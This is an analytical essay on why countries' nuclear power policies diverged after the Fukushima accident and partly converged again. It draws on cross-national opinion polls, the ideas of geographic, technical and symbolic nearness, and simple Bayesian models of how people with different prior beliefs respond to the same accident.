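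Belgium had been committed to leaving nuclear power since 2003, but it often appears in lists of countries that gave it up after Fukushima. *Phasing out nuclear power* (de Rougemont and Debiez, 2026), a paper for an anti-nuclear publication, groups it with Germany, Switzerland and Italy as countries that decided on an exit. *After the Fukushima Dust Settled* (van Hoeve) instead puts it with France among the countries that had only minor reactions and no policy change. Both descriptions can be correct, because Belgium had an exit policy after the accident but had adopted it earlier. A list of countries with an exit policy in 2012 can therefore include countries whose policy Fukushima did not change.

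Japan's decision is hard to classify for a different reason. In September 2012 a government council announced a strategy of closing each reactor after 40 years, building no more, and reaching zero nuclear power in the 2030s. The full cabinet never approved the strategy, and Skea and colleagues warned at the time that a change of government might end it, so it does not clearly count as a policy change. Japan did clearly change policy with a less famous reform that month, when it moved nuclear safety regulation from the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, to a separate agency.

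The two-year period also affects the result. Swiss voters didn't approve a legal ban on new reactors until 2017. France passed a law in 2015 to cut the nuclear share of its electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025, according to Power Technology, so for a few years even France officially planned to rely less on nuclear power, as Germany did. A longer period would include both decisions, but elections, prices and the falling cost of renewables would also have more time to influence the result.

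### How much of the divergence lasted

We can measure convergence as before, using the standard deviation (σ) of the countries' policy scores in the first table. It was 0.66 just before the accident, 0.94 two years later, and 0.66 again by late 2026. The ten countries had diverged and then converged, but some did not return to their original positions. Belgium moved from planning an exit to planning more reactors, and Germany went from postponing its exit to completing it.

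This result is fragile, because three of the countries scored as returning or undecided have not allowed any new or closed reactor to operate. If a country counts as having returned to nuclear power only when it lifts its ban or permits a reactor to run, Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan score −1 in 2026, and Italy also scores −1 just before the accident. The three values of σ then become 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98, so the divergence of 2011 has widened slightly.

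Germany has so far kept to its nuclear exit. Its last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than the 2011 law required. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, according to *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. But Lenta.ru's *Мерц отказался верить в спасение Германии при помощи мирного атома* (2026), which relies on the Russian state news agency TASS, reported in April that he considered the decision closed. In June, former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

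Belgium has reversed its policy further than any other country in the table. In May 2025 its parliament repealed the 2003 exit law by a large majority. Two reactors still closed permanently later that year because their retirement was already planned. Five of the country's seven reactors are now shut, and the other two have permission to run until 2035. The government wants to buy the whole fleet from the French company Engie, and dismantling stopped in April 2026 when negotiations began. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) gives a new target of 12 December for an outline agreement, after the two sides missed targets in October and November. They still disagree about the price.

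Taiwan finished phasing out nuclear power and began to reverse the phase-out within a few months. Opposition to nuclear power grew after Fukushima, and the government halted and sealed the unfinished fourth plant in 2014. A new governing party promised in 2016 to make the island nuclear-free by 2025. Nuclear power supplied 19% of Taiwan's electricity in 2011, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). The share fell to zero on 17 May 2025, when the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed.

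Three months later Taiwan held a referendum on restarting Maanshan. Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026) reports that 74.2% of those who voted were in favour. The proposal failed because it also needed yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, or 5,000,523, and it got 4,341,432, about 21.7%. The government still went ahead with plans for a restart. On 24 September 2026 the nuclear regulator approved the first stage of the plan, according to UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*, a summary of a *Taipei Times* report. The operator must still inspect the plant and pass further reviews, and the economics minister expects no restart before 2028.

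In Switzerland and Italy, politicians have moved back towards nuclear power faster than the companies that might build reactors. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new plants. Opponents then submitted more than 131,800 signatures against the change (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026), and citizens will vote on it on 28 February 2027. Construction may not follow even if they accept it. Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again—But No One Wants To*, found that neither of the two main nuclear power companies would commit to building, and thought a new plant unlikely before 2045.

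Italy's Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on construction, operation and waste. It does not authorise any plant or choose any site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026).

Japan has returned to nuclear power slowly. Fifteen reactors have restarted since the accident, and nuclear power supplied less than 10% of the country's energy in early 2026, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). The government's target is 20% by 2040. One of the restarted reactors is at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to the same company as Fukushima Daiichi. That reactor restarted in January 2026 after almost fourteen years offline, stopped twice because of faults,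 and began commercial operation in April.

In September 2026, the operator of another Japanese plant, Hamaoka, withdrew its application to restart two reactors. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that the company had falsified data about earthquake resistance and that the nuclear regulator had then accused it of trying to hide evidence. Japan separated this regulator from the economy ministry in 2012. The country has since dropped its plan to phase out nuclear power, but the separation remains in place and still affects how many reactors can run.

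France abandoned its short-lived plan to shrink its nuclear fleet. In February 2026 a decree replaced that plan with what Mazel (2026), in *Publication Of The Multiannual Energy Plan*, calls a revival of nuclear power. The earlier plan would have closed 14 reactors, according to Lautier, in *Le gouvernement décide de tout miser sur le nucléaire*, and the new one provides for six large reactors with an option on eight more. In August the government authorised preparatory work at the second of the three sites (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). EDF has yet to make its final investment decision, which Deye (2026), in *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, expects by the end of the year.

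### Energy prices, climate targets and demand

Governments that have moved back towards nuclear power give similar reasons. Italy's government, for example, cites rising electricity demand, climate targets, and the risks of importing energy, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Some of these reasons explain the timing better than others.

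Climate targets are the weakest explanation for the change of direction. Japan, Germany and Britain all had ambitious targets before March 2011 and expected nuclear power to help meet them, but the targets did not stop Germany or Japan from planning to phase it out. They may have made a return to nuclear power easier to justify later, especially as countries began to electrify heating and transport.

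Energy security fits the timing better, at least in Belgium. The government began negotiating to keep its two newest reactors open after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But Belgium had already extended the lives of two older reactors in 2015, so the war strengthened an existing retreat from its nuclear phase-out. Germany closed its last reactors during the same energy crisis. Like Fukushima, the crisis was a shock to many countries, and they responded differently.

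Taiwan fears a possible Chinese blockade. By 2025 natural gas produced almost half of its electricity, and in March 2026 a legislator cited a war game in which a blockade exhausted Taiwan's gas in ten days. Demand for electricity is also rising. Taiwan's chipmakers want a reliable supply, and Japan's energy plan of February 2025 called for maximum use of existing reactors partly because the government expected new AI data centres to need more power. Technology companies have also become customers for nuclear power, and in 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement to buy electricity from Three Mile Island, the site of the 1979 accident.

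Fear of nuclear accidents may have faded enough that governments would have returned to nuclear power even without the pressures on energy supply. The ten national histories cannot rule this out, because those pressures grew as the accident receded into the past. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* attributes the Swiss change to both, with concern about blackouts and climate targets outweighing the safety fears of 2011.

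Reopening a reactor is harder than closing one. By the time a government repeals its exit law, some reactors may be beyond repair, and the rest have to meet stricter safety rules than when they closed. Taiwan's power company concluded that it could not restart the oldest of its three plants because the equipment had deteriorated too far. *Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports a *Le Monde* estimate that restarting Belgium's closed reactors could cost €3–4 billion. Much of that money would go towards meeting safety standards adopted after Fukushima.

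## Whether a distant disaster is seen as relevant at home

Geographic distance clearly does not decide policy by itself. After Fukushima, Japan's neighbour South Korea kept its nuclear programme, while Germany, almost 9,000 kilometres from the plant, shut eight reactors at once. People who call a disaster "close to home" may also mean that they use the same technology, that it struck a country like theirs, or that it harmed them directly.

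### Four kinds of nearness

Geographic nearness is physical distance. Technical nearness is how similar a country's systems and operating conditions are to those where the disaster happened, which for Fukushima means similar reactors, earthquakes and tsunamis. Cultural or political nearness is whether people see the other country as comparable to their own, for example as equally rich, competent and well regulated. Exposure is whether the disaster harmed people in a country or could still harm them, through radiation, evacuation or lost income.

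Each kind predicts a different pattern of reactions to Fukushima.

| Kind of nearness | Where support for nuclear power should fall most |
|---|---|
| Geographic | East Asia, with smaller falls as distance increases |
| Technical | Countries with similar reactors, especially on coasts that have earthquakes |
| Cultural or political | Countries that see Japan as their equal in engineering and regulation |
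| Exposure to the harm | Japan, and places that the radiation reached or might have reached |

The predictions agree for South Korea, which is close to Japan and has similar reactors. They differ for Germany, which was far away and faced neither a large tsunami nor dangerous fallout, but had light-water reactors and saw Japan as a fellow industrial power.

A psychological theory supports the geographic prediction. According to construal level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly than nearby ones, so a faraway accident should worry them less. News editors also tend to give more space to events close to home.

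### Did support fall more in countries near Japan?

Ipsos (2011) surveyed 18,787 adults in 24 countries in mid-April, and 95% knew of the damage to the plant. National differences in opinion must therefore come mostly from how people interpreted the news.

The survey that covered the most countries was WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011), which ran in 47 countries from 21 March to 10 April. Overall support for nuclear energy fell from 57% to 49% and opposition rose from 32% to 43%, according to Together Magazine. However, the pre-earthquake figures are based on recollection. Interviewers asked people for their current view, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the radiation leak, and then what they had thought before the earthquake. People who have just been reminded of an accident may exaggerate how much it changed their minds.

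Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, analysed this poll for 42 countries and found that support had fallen more in countries farther from Japan, the opposite of the geographic prediction. They suggested that people far away had less accurate information, which made fear more likely. They also found that support fell slightly less where nuclear power supplied more of the electricity, and more where the press was less free.

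Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, reanalysed the same poll and reversed the result. Their sample had 23,331 people in 41 countries, without Japan, and support in it fell from 51% to 46.5%. They modelled the log-odds of support, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that a person favours nuclear energy. With the other factors held constant, the accident changed the log-odds by roughly

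−0.85 + 0.52 × (ln D − average of ln D)

where D is the distance in kilometres from Fukushima to the country's capital. The positive 0.52 means that the loss of support shrinks as distance grows. The estimated change was −1.5 in China, −0.81 in Finland and −0.36 in Brazil, which means that the odds of a given person supporting nuclear energy fell by about 78%, 56% and 30%. National percentages moved much less, because most people were firmly on one side already.

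But this distance effect was no longer statistically significant when Latré and colleagues left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Being close to Japan apparently mattered to its neighbours, but greater distance made no clear difference among the other countries. The largest fall in the sample, 19 percentage points, was in Iraq, which is far from Japan and produces no nuclear power.

Distance may not be the real cause even among Japan's neighbours. People there had more reason to fear radiation if engineers lost control of the damaged reactors. Several of these countries were also expanding or planning nuclear power, and some face similar earthquakes and tsunamis. A Chinese citizen who turned against nuclear power in March 2011 could have been thinking about fallout from Japan or about a new reactor down the coast, and we can't tell which from the poll.

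The two analyses of the same poll disagree partly because they handled the grouping of respondents by country differently. Everyone in a country has the same value for distance, so a poll of 24,000 people in 42 countries provides only 42 distances. A method that ignores this grouping will make weak patterns look certain. Latré and colleagues allowed for it, and they could not establish how Kim and colleagues had done so. The choice of countries also mattered. Kim and colleagues kept Morocco, where recorded support had risen by 20%, and left out Germany, while Latré and colleagues did the reverse.

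Polls taken before the accident avoid the problem of faulty memory. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, collected such polls and compared them with later ones in 28 countries. They measured acceptance as

A = F / (F + O)

where F is the share in favour and O the share opposed, so that undecided people drop out. On this measure, the overall WIN-Gallup figures fall from 0.64 to 0.53. Bauer and colleagues found no significant effect of distance unless they included Japan itself. They also describe the direction of the estimated effect in two incompatible ways, which matters little when it can't be distinguished from zero.

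The choice of baseline can also change a country's apparent reaction. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) reports little effect in Britain and the United States since 2005 and the largest effect in Germany. It is based on interviews with 23,231 people in 23 countries between July and September. But in two CBS News polls cited by Ramana (2011), American approval of new reactors fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% in March 2011. Americans may have been alarmed in March and calmer by the summer, or the difference may be due to the pollsters' questions and starting years.

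Some of the alarm faded elsewhere. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* put global support at 38% shortly after the accident, down from 54%, but a later Ipsos poll found 45%, according to NS Energy. Early surveys may therefore overstate the lasting change in opinion. None of the distance studies can show whether people in nearby countries stayed worried for longer.

Changes in policy did not match changes in public opinion here either. DW's *Chain reaction* (2011) reported that opposition to nuclear power grew most in Asia, but China's government kept building reactors even though support there fell by 14 points.

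### How technical differences limit learning

People in countries with reactors did not react more strongly to Fukushima than people in countries without them, so technical nearness did not determine public reactions. Latré and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, and Bauer and colleagues found that acceptance of nuclear power fell less where reactors were running. Familiarity or economic dependence may have offset the thought that the same thing could happen at home.

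Bauer and colleagues calculated that acceptance of nuclear power fell by a median of 0.333 across 17 countries after Chernobyl, compared with 0.165 across 32 countries after Fukushima. Technical similarity would predict a weaker reaction to Chernobyl than to Fukushima in Western countries and Japan, because their power stations did not use Chernobyl's Soviet reactor design. The two groups of countries differ, and Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe, where opinion changed more in places that received a higher dose. But the unfamiliar design evidently did not lead the public to ignore the accident.

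Officials and journalists made more use of the difference in reactor design. They could correctly say that no Chernobyl-type reactor was operating in their country, but they were wrong to infer that the accident held no lessons for them, because emergency planning, independent regulation and honesty about risk matter for any reactor.

Japan shows how dangerous it can be to assume that a distant disaster could not happen at home. *The Fukushima Disaster and the “Clash of Risk Cultures”* (Meissner 2019) reports research on how leading Japanese newspapers covered Chernobyl. Although the public was increasingly worried, the newspapers typically either called for further safety improvements or said there was no reason to think that anything similar could happen in Japan. Several argued that the country should export its nuclear technology to make the world safer. The International Atomic Energy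 Agency later concluded that a widespread belief in the absolute safety of Japanese nuclear power was a major factor in the Fukushima accident.

Finland made a similar distinction after Fukushima, between Finnish and Japanese technology, and acceptance there fell by only 7 points. Such a distinction can be sound, since a plant far from the sea does not need Japan's sea walls. But an inland plant could still lose the power for its cooling pumps, as Fukushima did. How much a country can learn from a foreign accident like this one therefore depends on whether its officials describe it as a tsunami or as a loss of power.

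### Exposure to the harm

Exposure had a strong effect in Japan itself. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation*, a review of research on the accident, cites national surveys in which anxiety about a nuclear accident rose from 19th among 51 hazards in 2008 to 2nd in 2012. By the time the last reactors went offline in 2012, 70% of Japanese people wanted to rely less on nuclear power, many more than in the weeks after the accident (Pew Research Center, 2012).

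Within Japan, people farther from the danger were sometimes more afraid than those closest to it. *Assessment of Radiation Risk Perception and Interest in Tritiated Water*, a study of people from a town near the plant, cites earlier research in which Tokyo and Osaka residents saw more nuclear risk than Fukushima residents who had not had to evacuate. In other studies, plant workers and people within five kilometres of a nuclear plant were the least worried, and people ten to twenty kilometres away were the most worried.

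One explanation is that people who live beside a plant know more about how it works. They may also depend on it for their jobs, and people who fear reactors may choose not to live there. People who had evacuated from Fukushima saw greater health risks than those who had returned, but the less worried may have been the first to go back.

Evidence from outside nuclear power is similarly mixed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people who lived closer to the World Trade Center judged the risk of terrorism to be greater, which is consistent with an effect of either geographic nearness or exposure. But Bishop found that after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, regions whose economies depended more on oil became more favourable to drilling than less dependent regions did. Latré and colleagues, who summarise both studies, attribute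 the reaction to the spill to self-interest. People close to an industrial accident may fear both the hazard and the loss of the industry.

The oil spill is therefore evidence against the idea that the most affected places will, as a rule, demand the strictest regulations. National governments do not consistently follow this pattern either. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 because of thalidomide, a medicine that had injured far more children in Europe.

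### How officials made Fukushima look near or far

Symbolic distance is the degree to which people present a foreign disaster as irrelevant to their own country, regardless of how far away it happened. Hoffman and Durlak (2016) studied it in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* by analysing official reports, regulations and testimony from the United States, France and Germany.

American officials treated Fukushima mainly as a technical problem that better preparation could solve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered inspections within weeks, and its task force produced twelve main recommendations in July 2011. The task force concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that American reactors could safely keep running. Officials defined the accident narrowly, as an extreme earthquake followed by an extreme tsunami, which made it seem a remote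 risk at home.

The same documents also contained enough evidence to argue the opposite, that Fukushima was relevant to American plants. Regulators had designed most American plants' protection against external hazards in the 1960s and 1970s and had seldom revisited it. Many plants lacked a clear guide for managing severe accidents, and many had no reliable instruments for monitoring their spent fuel pools. Similar weaknesses had made the Japanese accident worse.

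French officials also blamed extreme natural hazards. The country's technical institute for nuclear safety conceded that uncertainty about earthquakes kept it from judging with enough confidence how robust each facility was. It recommended a "hardened safety core", meaning extra protection for the equipment that must keep working in a disaster. Officials treated the uncertainty as a reason for better equipment, and no one in the official process cited it as a reason for fewer reactors. Protests in France each drew about 1,000 to 5,000 people, and the main news media largely ignored them.

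Hoffman and Durlak call such safety reports "fantasy documents", a sociologist's term for plans that serve to justify a risky activity but do little to prepare for its dangers. This seems too sweeping, because both countries required new safety measures, and a technical account of an accident can also be correct. They argue more persuasively that these reviews addressed how to run reactors safely but never whether to run them.

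Germany began in the same way. Just after the earthquake, Chancellor Angela Merkel told reporters, "We know how safe our plants are", and said that Germany did not face such serious earthquakes or tsunamis. On 14 March she said that the country could not "simply continue as normal", because the accident had happened in a highly developed country with high safety standards. Her emphasis had shifted from the difference in natural hazards to the similarity between two advanced industrial countries.

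Hoffman and Durlak give three reasons why the accident became a domestic matter in Germany. The first is that Germany's renewable energy industry was ready to replace nuclear power. Renewables had grown from 10% of the energy supply in 2005 to 20% in 2011, so a phase-out was practical and had commercial supporters.

German activists had also planned a protest well before the accident. It took place on 12 March, the day after the earthquake, when about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain in Baden-Württemberg, a state that was about to hold an election. The leaders of the Green Party said that Fukushima had shown nuclear power to be uncontrollable even in "a high-tech country like Japan". Japan's competence might otherwise have reassured people about nuclear power, but this argument gave Germans a reason to doubt their own.

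The German government appointed an ethics commission, led by the former environment minister Klaus Töpfer. Its members wrote that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima but that people's perception of them had. They noted that engineers' safety assessments rest on assumptions, such as the maximum height of a wave, and that events can prove those assumptions wrong. They recommended a complete phase-out. But Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had judged the country's plants much safer than Japan's and recommended no major change of policy, much as the American and French experts had. The technical evidence therefore does not explain why Germany's policy differed.

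The ethics commission cannot have caused Merkel's first reversal either, because she announced the shutdown of the oldest reactors in mid-March and the commission reported at the end of May. Supporters of nuclear power said she had set up the commission to make a political retreat look principled, and Hoffman and Durlak think there is probably some truth in this. The commission may still have helped turn a three-month suspension into a permanent exit.

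Hoffman and Durlak also attribute the protesters' success to cultural and political ties between Germany and Japan that go back to the German advisers who helped modernise Japan in the nineteenth century. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the United States has had close ties with Japan since the Second World War, yet American officials presented the accident as remote. The protesters needed Germans to think of Japan as technically advanced, which hardly required a shared history.

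The comparison covers only three countries, which differ in several ways, so it can't show which of the German conditions were essential. It also leaves out Switzerland and Italy, which turned against nuclear power too.

### News coverage in Germany, France and Japan

Newspapers can reduce symbolic distance by looking for the domestic angle of a foreign story. The media researchers Kepplinger and Lemke compared coverage in four European countries between 28 February and 10 April 2011. They found 211 German newspaper stories about German nuclear plants but only 50 French stories about French ones, according to Hoffman and Durlak, even though France depended far more on nuclear power. These are counts, not shares of coverage, so part of the gap exists because German newspapers wrote much more about the Fukushima accident in general. Swiss newspapers also covered the accident less than German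 ones did, yet Switzerland decided to give up nuclear power.

German and Japanese journalists differed even in what they thought the disaster was. Japanese media concentrated at first on the earthquake and tsunami, which caused nearly all of the deaths, while German media focused on the power plant from the beginning. Meissner interviewed 15 journalists from the two countries in 2014 to find out why. Christoph Neidhart, the Tokyo correspondent of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, was in Germany when the earthquake struck. He and his editor saw no need for him to return to Japan for a natural disaster, but he left at once when they heard about trouble at the plant.

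All five Tokyo correspondents for German media in Meissner's sample left the city for a time. The Japanese journalists hardly mentioned any concern about being there. Both groups faced the same radiation in the same city, so neither distance nor exposure can explain the difference.

Meissner attributes the difference largely to each country's history of argument about nuclear power. Some of the German correspondents recalled Chernobyl or a childhood fear of nuclear war, but none of the Japanese journalists mentioned history when explaining the coverage. They cited the difficulty of getting reliable information and their dependence on official sources. Japanese reporters often work from press clubs inside ministries and large companies, which encourages close relations with the people they cover. Advertising money may also have mattered. Japanese energy companies spent the equivalent of €810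 million on advertising in news outlets in 2010, while the German nuclear industry spent €121 million.

The Japanese television journalist Hajime Misawa moved from Osaka to Berlin later that March. He had been astonished that a German television crew had left Tokyo because of radiation. After experiencing the German debate, he became more aware of nuclear risk and came to admire the demonstrations. The accident seemed more relevant to him than before, even though he had moved thousands of kilometres away from it.

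This is one person's account, given three years after the event, and Meissner did not choose his interviewees to represent all journalists. The German reaction should not serve as the standard of accuracy either. Critics accused many German outlets of exaggeration, and Carsten Germis, another correspondent in Tokyo, said his editor pressed him for sensational stories he considered one-sided. Japanese outlets were too slow to report the meltdowns, but their focus on the tsunami was reasonable because it had caused most of the deaths.

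### Whether nearness is a cause or a product of argument

Merkel's two statements are the best evidence that political argument helps make a distant disaster seem relevant at home. In the few days between them, neither Germany's reactors nor its tsunami risk changed. The news from the plant got worse, but American and French officials received the same news. In Germany, unlike in those countries, organised opponents of nuclear power had a prominent platform, and the government had a strong reason to answer them.

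It is harder to show that symbolic distance affects policy. Hoffman and Durlak observe it mainly in official documents, and a government that has already decided to keep its reactors has a reason to argue in its reports that Japan was different. The distance in those reports may then be a result of the decision. To show that the distance came first, a researcher would have to measure how relevant officials thought the accident was before they chose a policy, and compare countries with similar political pressures.

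Physical and technical facts still limit what people can plausibly argue. German protesters could make Fukushima a domestic issue because Germany had 17 reactors. A politician in a country with no reactors and no plans for any would have had little to attack. In East Asia, fear of fallout probably contributed to the sharp change of opinion without much help from campaigners. Physical or technical closeness to a disaster is therefore a cause, but it mainly affects which arguments are available and does not determine which of them will win.

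The same countries also tend to react strongly to different accidents. Bauer and colleagues used polls from before and after Chernobyl and Fukushima in eleven countries, ten of them in Europe. The fall in acceptance of nuclear power after one accident was closely correlated with the fall after the other (r = 0.84), and Italy had the largest fall both times. The sample is small, and one or two countries could account for much of the correlation. But all eleven are far from Japan, and Chernobyl involved a different kind of reactor, so neither distance from Fukushima nor similarity of design explains the pattern well. Bauer and colleagues attribute it to cultural memory, meaning the images and expectations a society already has when the news arrives.

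## How prior beliefs change what people learn from the same event

A society's existing images and expectations of a technology can affect its reaction to an accident in two ways. They include an opinion about how dangerous the technology is, and they influence what people think the accident shows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, has a separate term for each, so we can work out what either would do alone.

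### How shared evidence can widen a gap

The rule is simplest when we use odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% is the same as odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a 40% chance of happening if reactors are dangerous and a 10% chance if they are safe. Its likelihood ratio is then 4. A ratio of 1 would make the accident irrelevant, and a ratio below 1 would make it evidence of safety.

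Two hypothetical countries, A and B, run similar reactors. Officials in A put the probability that the reactors are dangerous at 5%, while officials in B put it at 40%. Both then hear of an accident abroad that is four times as likely if the reactors are dangerous as if they are safe (a likelihood ratio of 4). A's odds rise from 0.053 to 0.21, a probability of 17%, and B's rise from 0.67 to 2.67, a probability of 73%. The gap between them grows from 35 to 55 percentage points, even though they agree about what the accident shows and neither has made a mistake.

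A more alarming accident would have brought them closer together. With a likelihood ratio of 50, A would move to 72% and B to 97%, a gap of only 25 points. B can't go much higher than 97%, so any further increase would come mostly from A.

To find the event that divides the two countries most, let a and b be their prior odds (the odds before the event) and L the likelihood ratio. The gap between their probabilities is

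gap = bL / (1 + bL) − aL / (1 + aL)

The gap is widest when a small increase in L would raise both probabilities equally, which happens at L = 1/√(ab). In this example, that is about 5.3, and the two countries' probabilities are 22% and 78%, equally far from 50%. The gap then shrinks as L increases, returning to 35 points at L = 1/(ab) = 28.5.

| Likelihood ratio | A's probability | B's probability | Gap in points | Who thinks danger more likely than not |
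|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 5% | 40% | 35 | Neither |
| 4 | 17% | 73% | 55 | B |
| 5.3 | 22% | 78% | 56 | B |
| 20 | 51% | 93% | 42 | Both |
| 28.5 | 60% | 95% | 35 | Both |
| 50 | 72% | 97% | 25 | Both |

Alarming evidence can widen the gap in this way only if the two starting probabilities add up to less than 100%. If A had started at 60% and B at 95%, the accident with a ratio of 4 would have moved them to 86% and 99%, cutting the gap from 35 points to 13. A first serious accident is therefore more likely to widen the gap between countries when most of them still consider the technology safe.

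Whether A and B have diverged at all depends on the scale. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The accident adds the same amount to both countries' log-odds, so the gap between them stays at 2.54 however shocking the accident is. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) cites several studies suggesting that people's own sense of uncertainty often follows log-odds. Percentage points matter more for policy, though, because a government weighing costs against risks needs to know how probable the harm is.

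After a series of accidents, A and B would eventually reach similar estimates. A second accident with a ratio of 4 would raise their estimates to 46% and 91%, and a third like it would raise them to 77% and 98%. This assumes that each accident is independent evidence. People would learn little more from three accidents caused by the same faulty valve than from the first one alone.

### When a change of belief changes policy

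Suppose each government closes its reactors once it thinks they are more likely than not to be dangerous. B then acts if the likelihood ratio is above 1.5, while A acts only if it is above 19. An accident with a ratio between those values leads only B to close its reactors. At a ratio of 4, A's estimate of the danger more than triples, but an observer might conclude that A learned nothing because its reactors are still running.

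Two governments can also adopt the same policy even as their beliefs move further apart. At a ratio of 20, both close their reactors, but their estimates differ by 42 points, up from 35 before the accident.

In practice the threshold for action also varies between countries. A government that simply compares costs and benefits should act when the probability of danger is greater than

cost of acting / harm that acting would prevent

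If A could replace its reactors cheaply, its threshold might be 15%, while B might depend on nuclear power so heavily that its threshold was 80%. After the accident with a ratio of 4, A would then close its reactors at 17%, and B would keep its reactors running at 73%. The less worried country would have the stricter policy, so knowing a country's prior belief is not enough to predict what it will do.

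The available alternatives can affect whether people support giving up nuclear power. *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (Rinscheid, 2019) followed more than 1,000 Swiss voters during a campaign before a referendum on the issue. Many stopped supporting the exit when it raised the prospect of importing electricity from coal, which they liked even less. Their feelings about nuclear power and their view of its risks also changed during the campaign, so the change in support did not reflect only a change in their threshold for backing an exit.

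### When people disagree about what an event shows

So far, A and B have agreed on the likelihood ratio. Suppose instead that they disagree about it after a breakdown that the safety systems contained. Officials in A say the safeguards worked and assign the accident a ratio of 0.8, which makes it mild evidence of safety. Officials in B say it should never have happened and assign it a ratio of 4. A's estimate falls from 5% to 4%, B's rises from 40% to 73%, and the gap between them almost doubles, from 35 to 69 percentage points.

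This kind of disagreement is harder to resolve because more evidence of the same sort widens it. After three such breakdowns, A would be at 3% and B at 98%. If both had used a ratio of 4, the same three events would have left them only 21 points apart.

People could read the Three Mile Island accident as evidence that nuclear plants were safe or that they were dangerous. Ten years later, the British journalist Henry Fairlie still took the industry's view, writing that "the fail-safe system worked", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The likelihood ratio depends on the facts of the accident and on how often people would expect such a breakdown in a safe plant and in a dangerous one.

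People can also draw different conclusions from the same news because they trust its source to different degrees. Suppose a regulator announces that the country's reactors are safe. Someone who trusts the regulator might think it has a 90% chance of saying so if they are safe and a 30% chance if they are dangerous, a likelihood ratio of one-third in favor of danger. A more suspicious person might think the regulator is most eager to reassure the public when it has something to hide, and put the chances at 60% and 90%, a ratio of 1.5. If both initially thought there was a 20% chance that the reactors were dangerous, the announcement would lower the first person's estimate to about 8% and raise the second's to about 27%. CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement* reports a result by Henderson and Gebharter (2021) that different views of a source's reliability can be enough to make people's beliefs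 diverge, even if they agree on everything else. An official inquiry may therefore fail to settle an argument in a country where many people distrust officials.

Contained breakdowns can mislead people with no particular stake in the technology. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses, which they define as events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and took more risks. If luck prevented the disaster, the near miss is poor evidence that the safeguards are adequate.

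### How supporters and opponents read the same breakdown

In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of a real breakdown that had not ended in catastrophe. When the breakdown involved nuclear power, supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Psychologists call it belief polarisation when the same evidence strengthens opposing views.

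Plous also studied reactions to a false alarm in the American system of nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. He divided participants by whether they thought deterrence made the United States safer, then had them all read the same article about the alarm. It had put the country on heightened readiness for war with the Soviet Union, and officials had recognised the mistake within three minutes. After reading the article, supporters of deterrence were more confident in it and tended to mention the safeguards in their comments, while opponents were more worried and tended to mention the breakdown.

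Plous concluded that people process information in a biased way to support what they already believe. Lord, Ross and Lepper had reached a similar conclusion in a 1979 experiment. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original position.

Only some later experiments have found this pattern. Jern and colleagues review several, including one on conspiracy theories about the assassination of President Kennedy and another on eight political issues, in which only people with strong prior beliefs moved apart. In an experiment on whether coffee caused a disease, people who drank no coffee became more convinced that it did, but heavy coffee drinkers did not change their minds. In an experiment on stereotypes about gay people, participants' general attitudes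 moved apart but their beliefs about the stereotypes did not. None of these experiments concerned an accident, so they are only indirect evidence on whether Plous's result holds more widely.

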